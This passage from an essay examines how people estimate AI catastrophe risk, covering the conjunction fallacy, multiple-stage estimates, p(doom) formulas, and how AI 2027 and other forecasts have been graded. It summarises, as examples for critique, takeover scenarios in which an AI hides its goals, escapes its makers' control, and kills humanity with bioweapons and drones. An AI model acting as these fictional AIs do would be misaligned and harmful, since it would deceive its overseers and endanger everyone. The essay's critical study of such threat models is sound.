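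The longer story therefore got more than three times the probability of the shorter one, even though the shorter one must be true whenever the longer one is. An invasion would be a good reason to break off relations, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the break would be *if* Poland were invaded, then don't lower that figure enough to allow for the chance of no invasion. None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, and some would surely have noticed the problem if they had seen both. But people usually come across a scenario without a shorter version to compare it with.

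Tversky and Kahneman mention a lawyer who fills gaps in a case by guessing at the motive. The guess makes the case more coherent and perhaps more convincing, but it also adds a claim, so the whole case is less likely to be true. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applied the finding to predictions about technology. It asked readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details "they tack onto" each prediction, which readers can also do with Yudkowsky's own later work.

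### Imagining too many futures

Consultants sell businesses the exercise of working through many scenarios as a cure for believing too strongly in one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years scoring experts' political forecasts, tried the exercise on some of his experts. One of his questions was whether Canada would break up. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock divided the question into branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and asked the experts for a probability for each.

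The experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise and 158% after it, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were otherwise his best forecasters. Their total reached 209%. After the experts scaled their answers back to 100%, the foxes were less accurate than at the start and no better than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2006), adds that the exercise raised the experts' estimates for events that never happened. The hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

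This is a problem for people who fear superintelligence. Someone who has spent months working out how an AI might take over should suspect that their estimate of the risk has drifted upwards, even if every scenario they considered was sensible. The effect is probably worse if they worked out ten disasters in detail and left "nothing much happens" as a single item. The effect also gives a little support to critics who dismiss such scenarios without studying them, but only a little, because the hedgehogs were worse forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research.

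Tetlock said in a class published by Edge that people are "tempted by rich narratives" and ask whether the story is interesting instead of whether the forecast is accurate. He still thought scenarios were useful for thinking about the past. After an event, people tend to forget how uncertain they were beforehand, and imagining how things could have gone differently reminds them.

### What films do to people's estimates

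Most people have seen AI take over only in fiction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggested that this produces a "good-story bias". He noted that few films show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it, because that would be dull to watch. Such an extinction therefore comes to seem far-fetched, though it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots. He proposed correcting for the bias by believing a little less in dramatic futures and a little more in boring ones.

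Critics who call AI risk science fiction usually find it reassuring to correct for the influence of films. Correcting for *The Terminator* should make a robot war seem less likely, but Bostrom thought that this kind of correction might raise our estimate of the total risk of extinction, because films have led people to neglect disasters that leave no survivors.

Bostrom's own list of ways humanity could end suddenly is open to the same suspicion. He ranked them roughly by probability, starting with the deliberate release of tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth; his example was a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a maths problem and kills the person who asked. Naturally occurring disease came ninth. He gave reasons for putting the robots first, such as the difficulty of defending against them, but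 a reader who applies his test would want to check those reasons carefully.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that novelists have to commit to specific details. He wrote a parody in which a hero boarding an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability, and a mysterious black disc from Stonehenge with 45% probability. No one could read a whole novel like this, so a novelist can't say "I don't know", as a forecaster can. The novelist has to choose the weapon, and the choice may have nothing to do with what the novelist thinks is likely.

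Yudkowsky noticed that people treat films as evidence of what has happened before, even though they rarely believe that films predict the future. When he said, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened. He once did the same thing himself, during a discussion of brain implants. Someone pointed out that a character in one of Vinge's novels had them and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

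Fiction can therefore mislead people who fear AI because of *The Terminator* and people who laugh at the fear because of it. The film also makes people picture marching robots and a long war, so they argue about who would win, and a machine winning without a fight seems stranger than it should.

Yudkowsky also thought that people who ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped most of the necessary reasoning. They need a reason to single out that future from an enormous number of possible ones before they ask whether it is true. This is a good objection to taking questions from films, and it applies equally to scenarios by people who fear AI. A detailed story of a takeover needs some evidence for choosing its events over all the others that would have been equally convincing.

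### One story and twenty routes

A story can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. Suppose a takeover story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, even though a reader who agreed with each step in turn could feel that the conclusion was almost proved.

If a disaster can happen by twenty independent routes, each with a 2% chance, a critic could call any one of them far-fetched and have a 98% chance of being right. But the chance that none of the twenty happens is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster. If the critic proves that one route is impossible, the chance of disaster falls only to 32%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome reached through one chain of likely steps seem more probable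 than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many routes there are to an AI disaster or how likely each one is. If each of the twenty had a 0.2% chance instead of 2%, the total would be about 4%. Most people can't intuitively tell 2% from 0.2%, and in Istanbul a single added detail more than tripled professionals' estimates. A long list of possible disasters is therefore a weak argument unless there is a reason for the probability given to each.

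The routes are also unlikely to be independent. For example, many takeover stories require a machine with a dangerous goal that its makers failed to notice, and if no such machine exists, none of those stories can happen. The table shows how much this dependence matters when the overall chance of each route stays at 2%.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | Chance of at least one disaster |
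|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 2% | 33% |
| 40% | 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

A critic gains much more by attacking the shared condition than by mocking one of the routes, because in any of the last three rows, showing that the condition is false removes all twenty routes at once. Pinker and Chiang both take this approach, whether or not their objections succeed. Pinker argues that engineers need not give machines a wish to dominate, and Chiang doubts self-improvement, which some of the routes depend on.

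### Multiplying the stages

If every step in a story lowers its probability, a sceptic can list the steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. The statistician Nate Silver used this method in August 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. He named six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. With two stages left, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%.

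Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this example to illustrate three mistakes. The first is failing to imagine the later stages properly. If Trump survives the first four stages, he must be more popular than Silver thought, so the last two should be easier for him. The second is assuming that every stage is necessary, when some may be avoidable. The third is avoiding extreme probabilities. Ten steps that each have a 99% chance are about 90% likely to all happen, but someone who won't go above 90% for any step will put the total at most at about 35%. A sceptic who keeps adding steps can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later write-up, points out that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find such arguments especially persuasive.

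All three are real mistakes, but "multiple-stage fallacy" is an unfortunate name for them. If an outcome needs several things to happen, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Trump's victory is also weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy.

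The name also makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding the error in it. Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman had multiplied about thirty probabilities. After reading his response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), one reader concluded that he hadn't made the errors. Another partly agreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that if everything needed to keep a body frozen went well, cryonics had probably become popular and well funded, which would also improve the chance of revival. This reader thought nobody could adjust thirty numbers for every such surprise. A participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters there used the method "all the time".

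People worried about AI also multiply the probabilities of separate stages. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He acknowledged that adding premises tends to lower the answer, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He also treated his answer as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate was now more than 10%.

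*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how to allow for more than one route. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its power.) The paper's formula has two paths, both of which require transformative AI and then an AI takeover. On one path, the AI has the wrong goals. On the other, its goals are good but people can't correct it. The formula multiplies along each path and then adds the two results:

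p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance of a takeover if it exists, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong, and p₄ the chance that people can't correct it if its goals are right. If all four are 50%, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Someone who considered only the first path would miss a third of the risk. The formula can't show whether there is a third path nobody has thought of.

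### A dispute between two worried people

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer listed five ways humanity could escape and estimated the chance of each. The reviewer gave a 10% chance that no one would ever build superintelligence, a 70% chance that ordinary training would make it safe, and a 70% chance that better methods would if ordinary training didn't. If those failed too, the reviewer gave a 60% chance that people would notice the danger in time and shut the AI down, and if they didn't, a 20% chance that it would be unable to defeat humanity. Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives a 2.6% chance that all five do.

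The reviewer didn't find this figure comforting, and noted that it implied a person was more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. But it is far lower than the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, a researcher at their institute, MIRI, replied that the figure reflected all three mistakes Yudkowsky had described. The reviewer had anticipated this objection and answered that each number already assumed the earlier escapes had failed.

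Estimating each step as if the earlier ones had already happened is harder than it sounds. If ordinary training has failed to make an AI safe, the problem is probably harder than the reviewer thought, so the better methods are also less likely to work. Suppose their chance of working falls from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a timely shutdown falls from 60% to 40%. The total probability then rises from 2.6% to about 8%. The reviewer may have allowed for this already, but the numbers alone are not enough to tell.

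Harms also thought the list left out other routes to disaster. People might use an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible, which the reviewer had considered separately and given 8%. Humanity might gradually lose control through competition, without any AI attacking it, or face dangers no one has foreseen. He argued that a future in which people stay in charge also depends on many assumptions, and that we should doubt whether anyone has listed all the ways it could fail.

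The reviewer sees doom as the outcome that requires many steps, because it depends on a series of failures. Harms thinks safety could equally be that outcome, because people must avoid every kind of failure for as long as superintelligence exists. But he gave an example of how reasoning this way about safety can mislead. Someone who guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each year with superintelligence will conclude that it has a 63% chance of being killed within a century, even though the 99% was only a guess that sounded modest. Dividing the future into steps can make either outcome look unlikely, so the argument has to be about the particular steps.

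### The ending of *AI 2027*

Pinker quotes *AI 2027* under the heading "Really? Really?" In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months building factories and solar panels, and the Dow Jones index passes one million. Shortly afterward, in mid-2030, the AI secretly releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. It waits until they have infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and submarines.

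The passage sounds absurd, and it almost certainly won't all happen as described, because it is so detailed. If a paragraph contains ten independent details and each has an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a thousand. The same would be true of an equally detailed account of how 2030 turned out well. Pinker is therefore right to disbelieve the story, but to dismiss its outcome too, he would need to show that the outcome depends on the details that make the story sound absurd. It clearly doesn't depend on the chemical spray or the Dow.

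He then reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers extinction by AI in any form, and most forms would not involve Consensus-1. But because it comes just after the story, it looks like Alexander's odds on the story itself.

Pinker also notes that 2027 was the authors' "modal", or most likely, year when they published the scenario, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely single year can still be unlikely. Seven is the most common total when you roll two dice, but it comes up only one time in six. People who read only the title *AI 2027* won't know that the date is a modal year, and the scenario's authors are partly to blame if readers take it as a firm prediction.

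The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, chose the form because so few people had described in concrete detail how superintelligence might arrive. This is a reasonable motive, since a dated forecast is easier to check and criticise than a vague one, and people have already begun checking this one. The project also wrote a second ending, in which people slow down and keep control. This helps, because it discourages readers from treating either ending as settled. But Tetlock's foxes considered more than two possible futures and still gave them far too much probability, and the project spent much longer on its story than his experts spent on Canada's future.

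### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company trains an AI named Sable, which escapes the company's control and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to make an abstract argument feel concrete, and they present only its ending as a prediction.

One can reasonably predict an ending without predicting the path. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the moves but can safely expect to lose. But that confidence comes from a long record of beginners losing to grandmasters, and there is no such record for people and superintelligences. The book's prediction about the ending therefore has to rest on its arguments about goals and power, which the story of Sable illustrates but does not strengthen.

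Even sympathetic readers had doubts about this way of writing. Alexander, who shares much of the authors' fear, thought in his review that the story was more dramatic than it needed to be. Bentham's Bulldog complained that the whole book had an "annoying habit of giving metaphors and parables instead of arguments", citing its comparison of AI training to evolution. Harms disagreed, and thought the book gave simple arguments and then explained the intuition behind them at length, which is what readers new to the subject most need. He described it as a deliberately short introduction for the general public, and said that a non-expert who finished it as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake.

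That is a sensible standard for any book on a strange and disputed subject, but the story makes it harder to meet. Vivid, causally connected events make an outcome feel more probable whether or not it is, and a warning that the events are invented may not undo the effect. Yudkowsky knew this in 2007, when he wondered how much damage a two-hour film could do to someone's judgement and asked, "why invite the vampire into your house?" He was objecting to people who use films as evidence. He and Soares don't use Sable that way, but their readers might.

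### Looking for the broken step

Narrative plausibility is therefore a bad measure of how likely a disaster is, but reading a scenario critically can still expose flaws, such as a missing step or two steps that contradict each other. A story is flawed, for example, if an AI hides from people because it needs them to run its power stations, then kills them all before it has any other source of electricity.

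*AI 2027* passes this test, because Consensus-1 builds its factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. Pinker could reply that it builds them impossibly fast, or that people would notice what they were for. Either objection would be better than disbelief, because it would give people a specific step to investigate. The Daily Wire's complaint about the missing steps in Coxon's warning was useful for the same reason.

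When a critic finds a broken step in a story, the flaw matters less if the author can replace that step. If the chemical spray wouldn't work, the AI could use weapons that don't need one, and the story would hardly change. But if training can't produce a hidden goal, the story fails, and so does every other story that depends on one.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. One coherent account of how a computer program might physically harm someone is enough to answer a critic who says that it never could. An outcome must also be at least as probable as any one story that leads to it, but for a story as detailed as the one Pinker quotes, that minimum is close to zero.

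People who assess risks professionally sometimes use "plausibility" in a different sense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases it on how good the evidence is and whether it supports or counts against the risk. It rates the evidence for each property separately, then labels how plausible that property is. A story's rating on this test would not depend on how well it is told. Applying the test to *AI 2027* would shift attention from the drones and submarines to the AI's hidden goal, which researchers can look for in real models.

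## How the forecasts of novelists, critics and scenario writers have fared

Enough time has passed to check some predictions by novelists, critics of the AI risk argument and AI scenario writers. Graders disagree, though, about what counts as a prediction and what counts as a correct one.

A business partner of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects a technological paradise, said that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had been accurate. Dan Luu, a programmer, checked the list the partner had cited and found that only 4 of its 59 gradable predictions, or 7%, had come true.

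### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics asked him how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. He wanted to test people who had thought hard about technology but weren't famous for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, sometimes called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb described the work in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), and Karnofsky interpreted the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

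Arb searched only the writers' nonfiction for predictions. It collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the total. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or unclear, which covered ambiguous predictions and near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts only those rated 4 or 5 and leaves out the unclear ones.

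| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right, leaving out unclear | Share right, counting unclear as wrong | Share right on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that cars would hover a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw satellites that would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it. He was right several times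 in predicting that something impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

Karnofsky judged Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor. He thought their combined record might fairly be called "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He argued that today's AI forecasters put far more work into their predictions than these writers did, and that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough reason to take the forecasters' warnings seriously.

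Luu disagreed in a September 2022 essay. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summed up the essay's verdict on futurists as "overall quite bad". Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the best of those with enough clear predictions to score got 10% right. Arb's scores for the novelists were higher partly because Karnofsky left out near misses, which Luu thinks should count as misses. Counting every unclear case as wrong lowers the novelists' scores by three to nine points, but all of them still score well above Luu's futurists.

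Luu also complained that some of the passages Arb marked as right were not really predictions, a problem that is harder to correct for. One was a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport by making the results predictable. Another was a claim that something "may well" happen, which can't turn out to be false. Few of the predictions gave a date and a measurable result, so we can't infer much from their 45% hit rate about the accuracy of forecasts that do.

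Luu also doubted that modern forecasters had improved much by stating probabilities. In one report that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on the assumed fall in the price of computing, which Luu thought was more or less a guess. This criticism of the method is fair, but the same report put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at only a little over 10%, and if that estimate was wrong, events since then suggest it was too low.

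Arb's exercise shows that you can infer very little about whether someone can forecast from the fact that they are a novelist. Asimov and Heinlein wrote in the same genre in the same decades, but on difficult predictions Asimov was right about half the time and Heinlein almost never. Arb didn't score predictions by Chiang, Stross or Egan, so the exercise provides no direct evidence about them.

### Pinker and the trophies

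Nobody has reviewed the critics' writings the way Arb reviewed Asimov's. The closest equivalent is the list of Pinker's statements in Alexander's October 2026 open letter to him. Alexander, Pinker's opponent in the dispute, chose the statements to embarrass him, so the list shows that Pinker made some bad predictions but not how often he makes them.

By Alexander's account, Pinker at first doubted, in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 the dispute became more specific. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably give the right total when told that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

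In early 2023 Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that current AIs couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

The 2022 guess proved wrong within about a year, because GPT-4 could add one trophy to two. The 2023 statement is harder to judge, because it depends on what "it" refers to. A test score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. But Pinker was badly wrong if "it" means the length of the software tasks that models can finish, which has no such ceiling and has grown roughly exponentially.

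By the autumn of 2026, Alexander could compare the trophies with the Navier–Stokes problem, which an internal OpenAI model had just solved. Mathematicians had worked for generations on whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. It was one of several famous open problems that AI solved in 2026. Anyone who thought in 2022 that language models would stay bad at sums would have had to think such results impossible.

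A forecast about programming also proved too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares large software tasks whose results are easy to check with a more general set of programming tasks. For each group, it estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about 20 times greater for the easily checked tasks. The writer, who worries about AI, had expected it to be only about four times greater and admitted the error.

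That gap gives Pinker some support, though. He has always said that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and a machine whose reach varies twentyfold between two kinds of programming fits that description well. His general view of intelligence has held up better than the forecasts he drew from it. He seems to have reasoned that a model's particular failures would last because it had no general intelligence, but developers can fix one failure after another without building a mind that is good at everything.

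### Chiang's blurry JPEG

Chiang made his best-known claims about what language models can do in "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by throwing away some of a picture's detail, and the computer fills the gaps with plausible guesses when someone opens it. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT had done something similar to the text of the web, which would explain why it paraphrased fluently and made things up.

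His main evidence was GPT-3's arithmetic. The model could nearly always add two-digit numbers, but got only about 10% of sums right when the numbers had five digits. Few web pages contain any given sum, so it couldn't have memorised most of its correct answers. But it hadn't learned the rules of arithmetic either, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1.

Chiang's picture of a blurry copy of the web was accurate for GPT-3. He also pointed out that the best way to compress a huge file of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator. Compressing the web well enough might therefore amount to understanding it, but Chiang claimed that ChatGPT had not got that far. By late 2026 his picture no longer fitted what the best models could do. A new proof about fluid flow, for example, can't be a blurred version of a web page, because no such page existed. His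 explanation of why models invent facts has lasted better, since they still do it.

The essay also predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text written by ChatGPT out of GPT-4's training data. Chiang compared training on such text to resaving a JPEG, which gets blurrier each time. He argued that if a company won't train its next model on the last one's writing, that writing probably isn't good enough for people either. OpenAI never published a list of GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction. But developers now deliberately train models on text that other models have written, so by Chiang's test that text has become good enough. They mostly keep text that passes some check, such as a program that runs or a sum that comes out right. Chiang's comparison fails here because resaving a JPEG involves no such selection.

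Some critics have done better. In a 2017 lecture, Stross predicted convincing fake video and propaganda aimed at individual voters. Fake video has arrived. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's autumn 2025 review of the scenario, noted that OpenAI's video app Sora had reached third place in the App Store within 48 hours of its release. Stross's prediction about propaganda is more doubtful, and graders of Kokotajlo's forecasts have counted a similar one against Kokotajlo.

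Forecasters can also score well by always betting that little will change, since they will usually be right. Luu gave a perfect score to Bryan Caplan, who by 2022 had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people with wild expectations. Luu admired the judgement this took, but noted that the method would never predict a big change until the change was already very likely. A long run of wins is therefore little evidence that a forecaster can foresee a rare big change.

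### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The blog post described year by year how he thought AI would develop. In *Introducing AI 2027*, written in 2025, Alexander wrote that "He got it all right", and then corrected himself. Kokotajlo had predicted that the US would limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen.

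Two of those three mistakes were about things that happened sooner than he expected. That's unusual for a futurist, since Kurzweil and Clarke mostly expected things to happen sooner than they did.

Alexander wasn't a neutral grader, however. He co-wrote Kokotajlo's new scenario and was using the old one to introduce it. There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote blog posts about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember this one because it turned out well. If a hundred people each guess six coin tosses, one or two will probably get every toss right. Kokotajlo's post was far more detailed than a guess at six coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its success, but it may explain part.

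The post also stopped before the part that people argue about, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The announcement of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Kokotajlo as saying that he had meant to keep writing predictions "all the way to AGI and beyond, but chickened out". He therefore succeeded in predicting the years when AI was useful, unreliable and under human control.

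### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors continued his earlier scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. They included many numbers, which made the scenario much easier to grade than Asimov's essays.

The scenario writers have graded their own forecasts more than once. For each numerical prediction, they estimate how fast reality is moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 65%, events that the scenario puts a year apart would happen about a year and a half apart.

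| Time of grading | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | A reader | About one month behind |
| February 2026 | The scenario's publisher | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| August 2026 | Three of the publisher's forecasters | Roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | The same team, on one measure | Five months ahead |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, by a reader of the scenario, judged its predictions for mid-2025 more favorably than the scenario's writers did, and said that events had "substantially vindicated" them. The writers found one bad miss in that period. They had expected the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

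The February figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while a company in the scenario reached that value in June. The authors averaged by category because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher figure, 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

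The length of coding task that models could do was growing at 104% of the predicted pace by one curve and 66% by another. There were two curves because the graph that the AI Futures Project first published contained an error. The project had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It told a reader that its estimate of the speedup at the end of that year was about the same as its earlier estimate for the beginning.

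Most of the scenario's descriptions were on track, according to the AI Futures Project. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants that few people used, while coding agents caught on quickly. The scenario put the leading American companies three to nine months apart, but the gap was at most two. The authors admitted that some of these predictions were easy, and that one long passage on how developers train a model was already true when they wrote it. A reader objected that they never said how often "frequently updated" meant. Luu made the same complaint about Asimov, though here it affects a smaller share of the claims.

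In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Progress may well have sped up, but they had also dropped old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmarks with that bad miss. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but less sense for grading the whole forecast.

The biggest error they reported was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters often think this about measures that contradict their forecasts. Their section on mid-2026 was also "more of a miss". In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by then, but as far as they knew this had not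 happened. The leading American companies also had not secured themselves against criminal hackers as well as the scenario's company had.

The scenario's predictions have been more accurate about machines than about governments and the public. This should worry anyone who relies on the whole scenario, because its later chapters depend heavily on what the US and Chinese governments do.

### Five months ahead

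In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level not reached in the *AI 2027* scenario until five months later.

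Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Over the year before that, Kokotajlo's estimates had moved both earlier and later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the METR estimate, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

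Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the 4%. But a forecaster who is surprised first by how slowly things go and then by how fast is probably too sure of the numbers in between, and probably of the new forecast too.

The figure of five months also depends on METR's estimate, which METR put at between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. One was that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. Another concerned informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculated that a researcher who really worked even seven times faster would rather lose 91% of the company's experimental computing power than lose the latest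 models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 30%, which implies that they worked about 1.3 times as fast.

Tadepalli also argued that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon surpass people at everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was much more worried but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought many people were reacting to things they should have noticed months earlier, and wrote, "Past predictive failures are not what is important." That may be true for someone who can weigh the new evidence, but other readers have little to go on except past forecasting failures and successes.

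### What capability leaves open

Many of the critics' objections don't depend on what machines can do, so a stronger model can't refute them. GPT-6's ability has no bearing on Chiang's claim that technologists are describing their own companies when they warn about AI, Cegłowski's comparison of AI fears with religion, or Merchant's charge that predictions of doom are good marketing. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, and no test result can disprove that. Pinker argues that engineers need not give a machine the goal of dominating people, and a machine's success at solving equations doesn't show what goals it has.

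This shouldn't count in the critics' favour, because results can't support an objection that no result could refute. Events have overtaken one particular reason for calm, that machines would stay too limited to be dangerous, but not the critics in general. People who relied on that reason should now be more worried. The formula for p(doom) given earlier puts the risk at about 19% when every number is 50%. Raising only the chance of transformative AI to 90% makes it about 34%. The other three numbers, which cover takeover, goals and correction, have to be estimated from other evidence.

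*AI 2027* has the same limitation. Pinker remarked in late November that the year in its title was "about six weeks from now", but the scenario's AI doesn't kill anyone until mid-2030, so events in 2027 will test only its account of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that follow from that account, and people lose control of AI in only one of them. Both endings share every prediction graded so far, so those grades can't show which ending is more likely.

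## How AI safety writers have answered

Events can't settle most of these objections, so people who fear superintelligence have had to argue with the critics. Some have answered line by line and others with jokes. One recommended damaging a critic's reputation, and in September 2026 another issued a challenge that he and the man he challenged both compared to a duel.

### Twenty-two numbered points

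In 2017, MIRI published one of the most thorough replies to any outside critic, Matthew Graves's response to Cegłowski's talk. Graves paraphrased each of the 22 objections in a sentence or two and then answered it.

This form makes it hard to skip the awkward points. For example, Cegłowski had said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of getting the ethics of a self-improving machine right on the only try. Graves agreed and said nobody should attempt it. He wanted researchers to aim for machines that do limited tasks and tolerate their makers' mistakes. Cegłowski also complained that the case for AI risk depends on words that change meaning mid-argument. Graves accepted that this was true of "a lot of low-grade futurism", but said he knew of no example in Bostrom's work.

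A numbered list gives a joke about emus the same space as a serious argument about self-improvement, and it encourages readers to keep score. If each of Graves's 22 answers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 10%. A critic can therefore nearly always find a weak answer and treat the whole reply as a failure, while a supporter can count 20 good answers and overlook that one of the other two mattered most.

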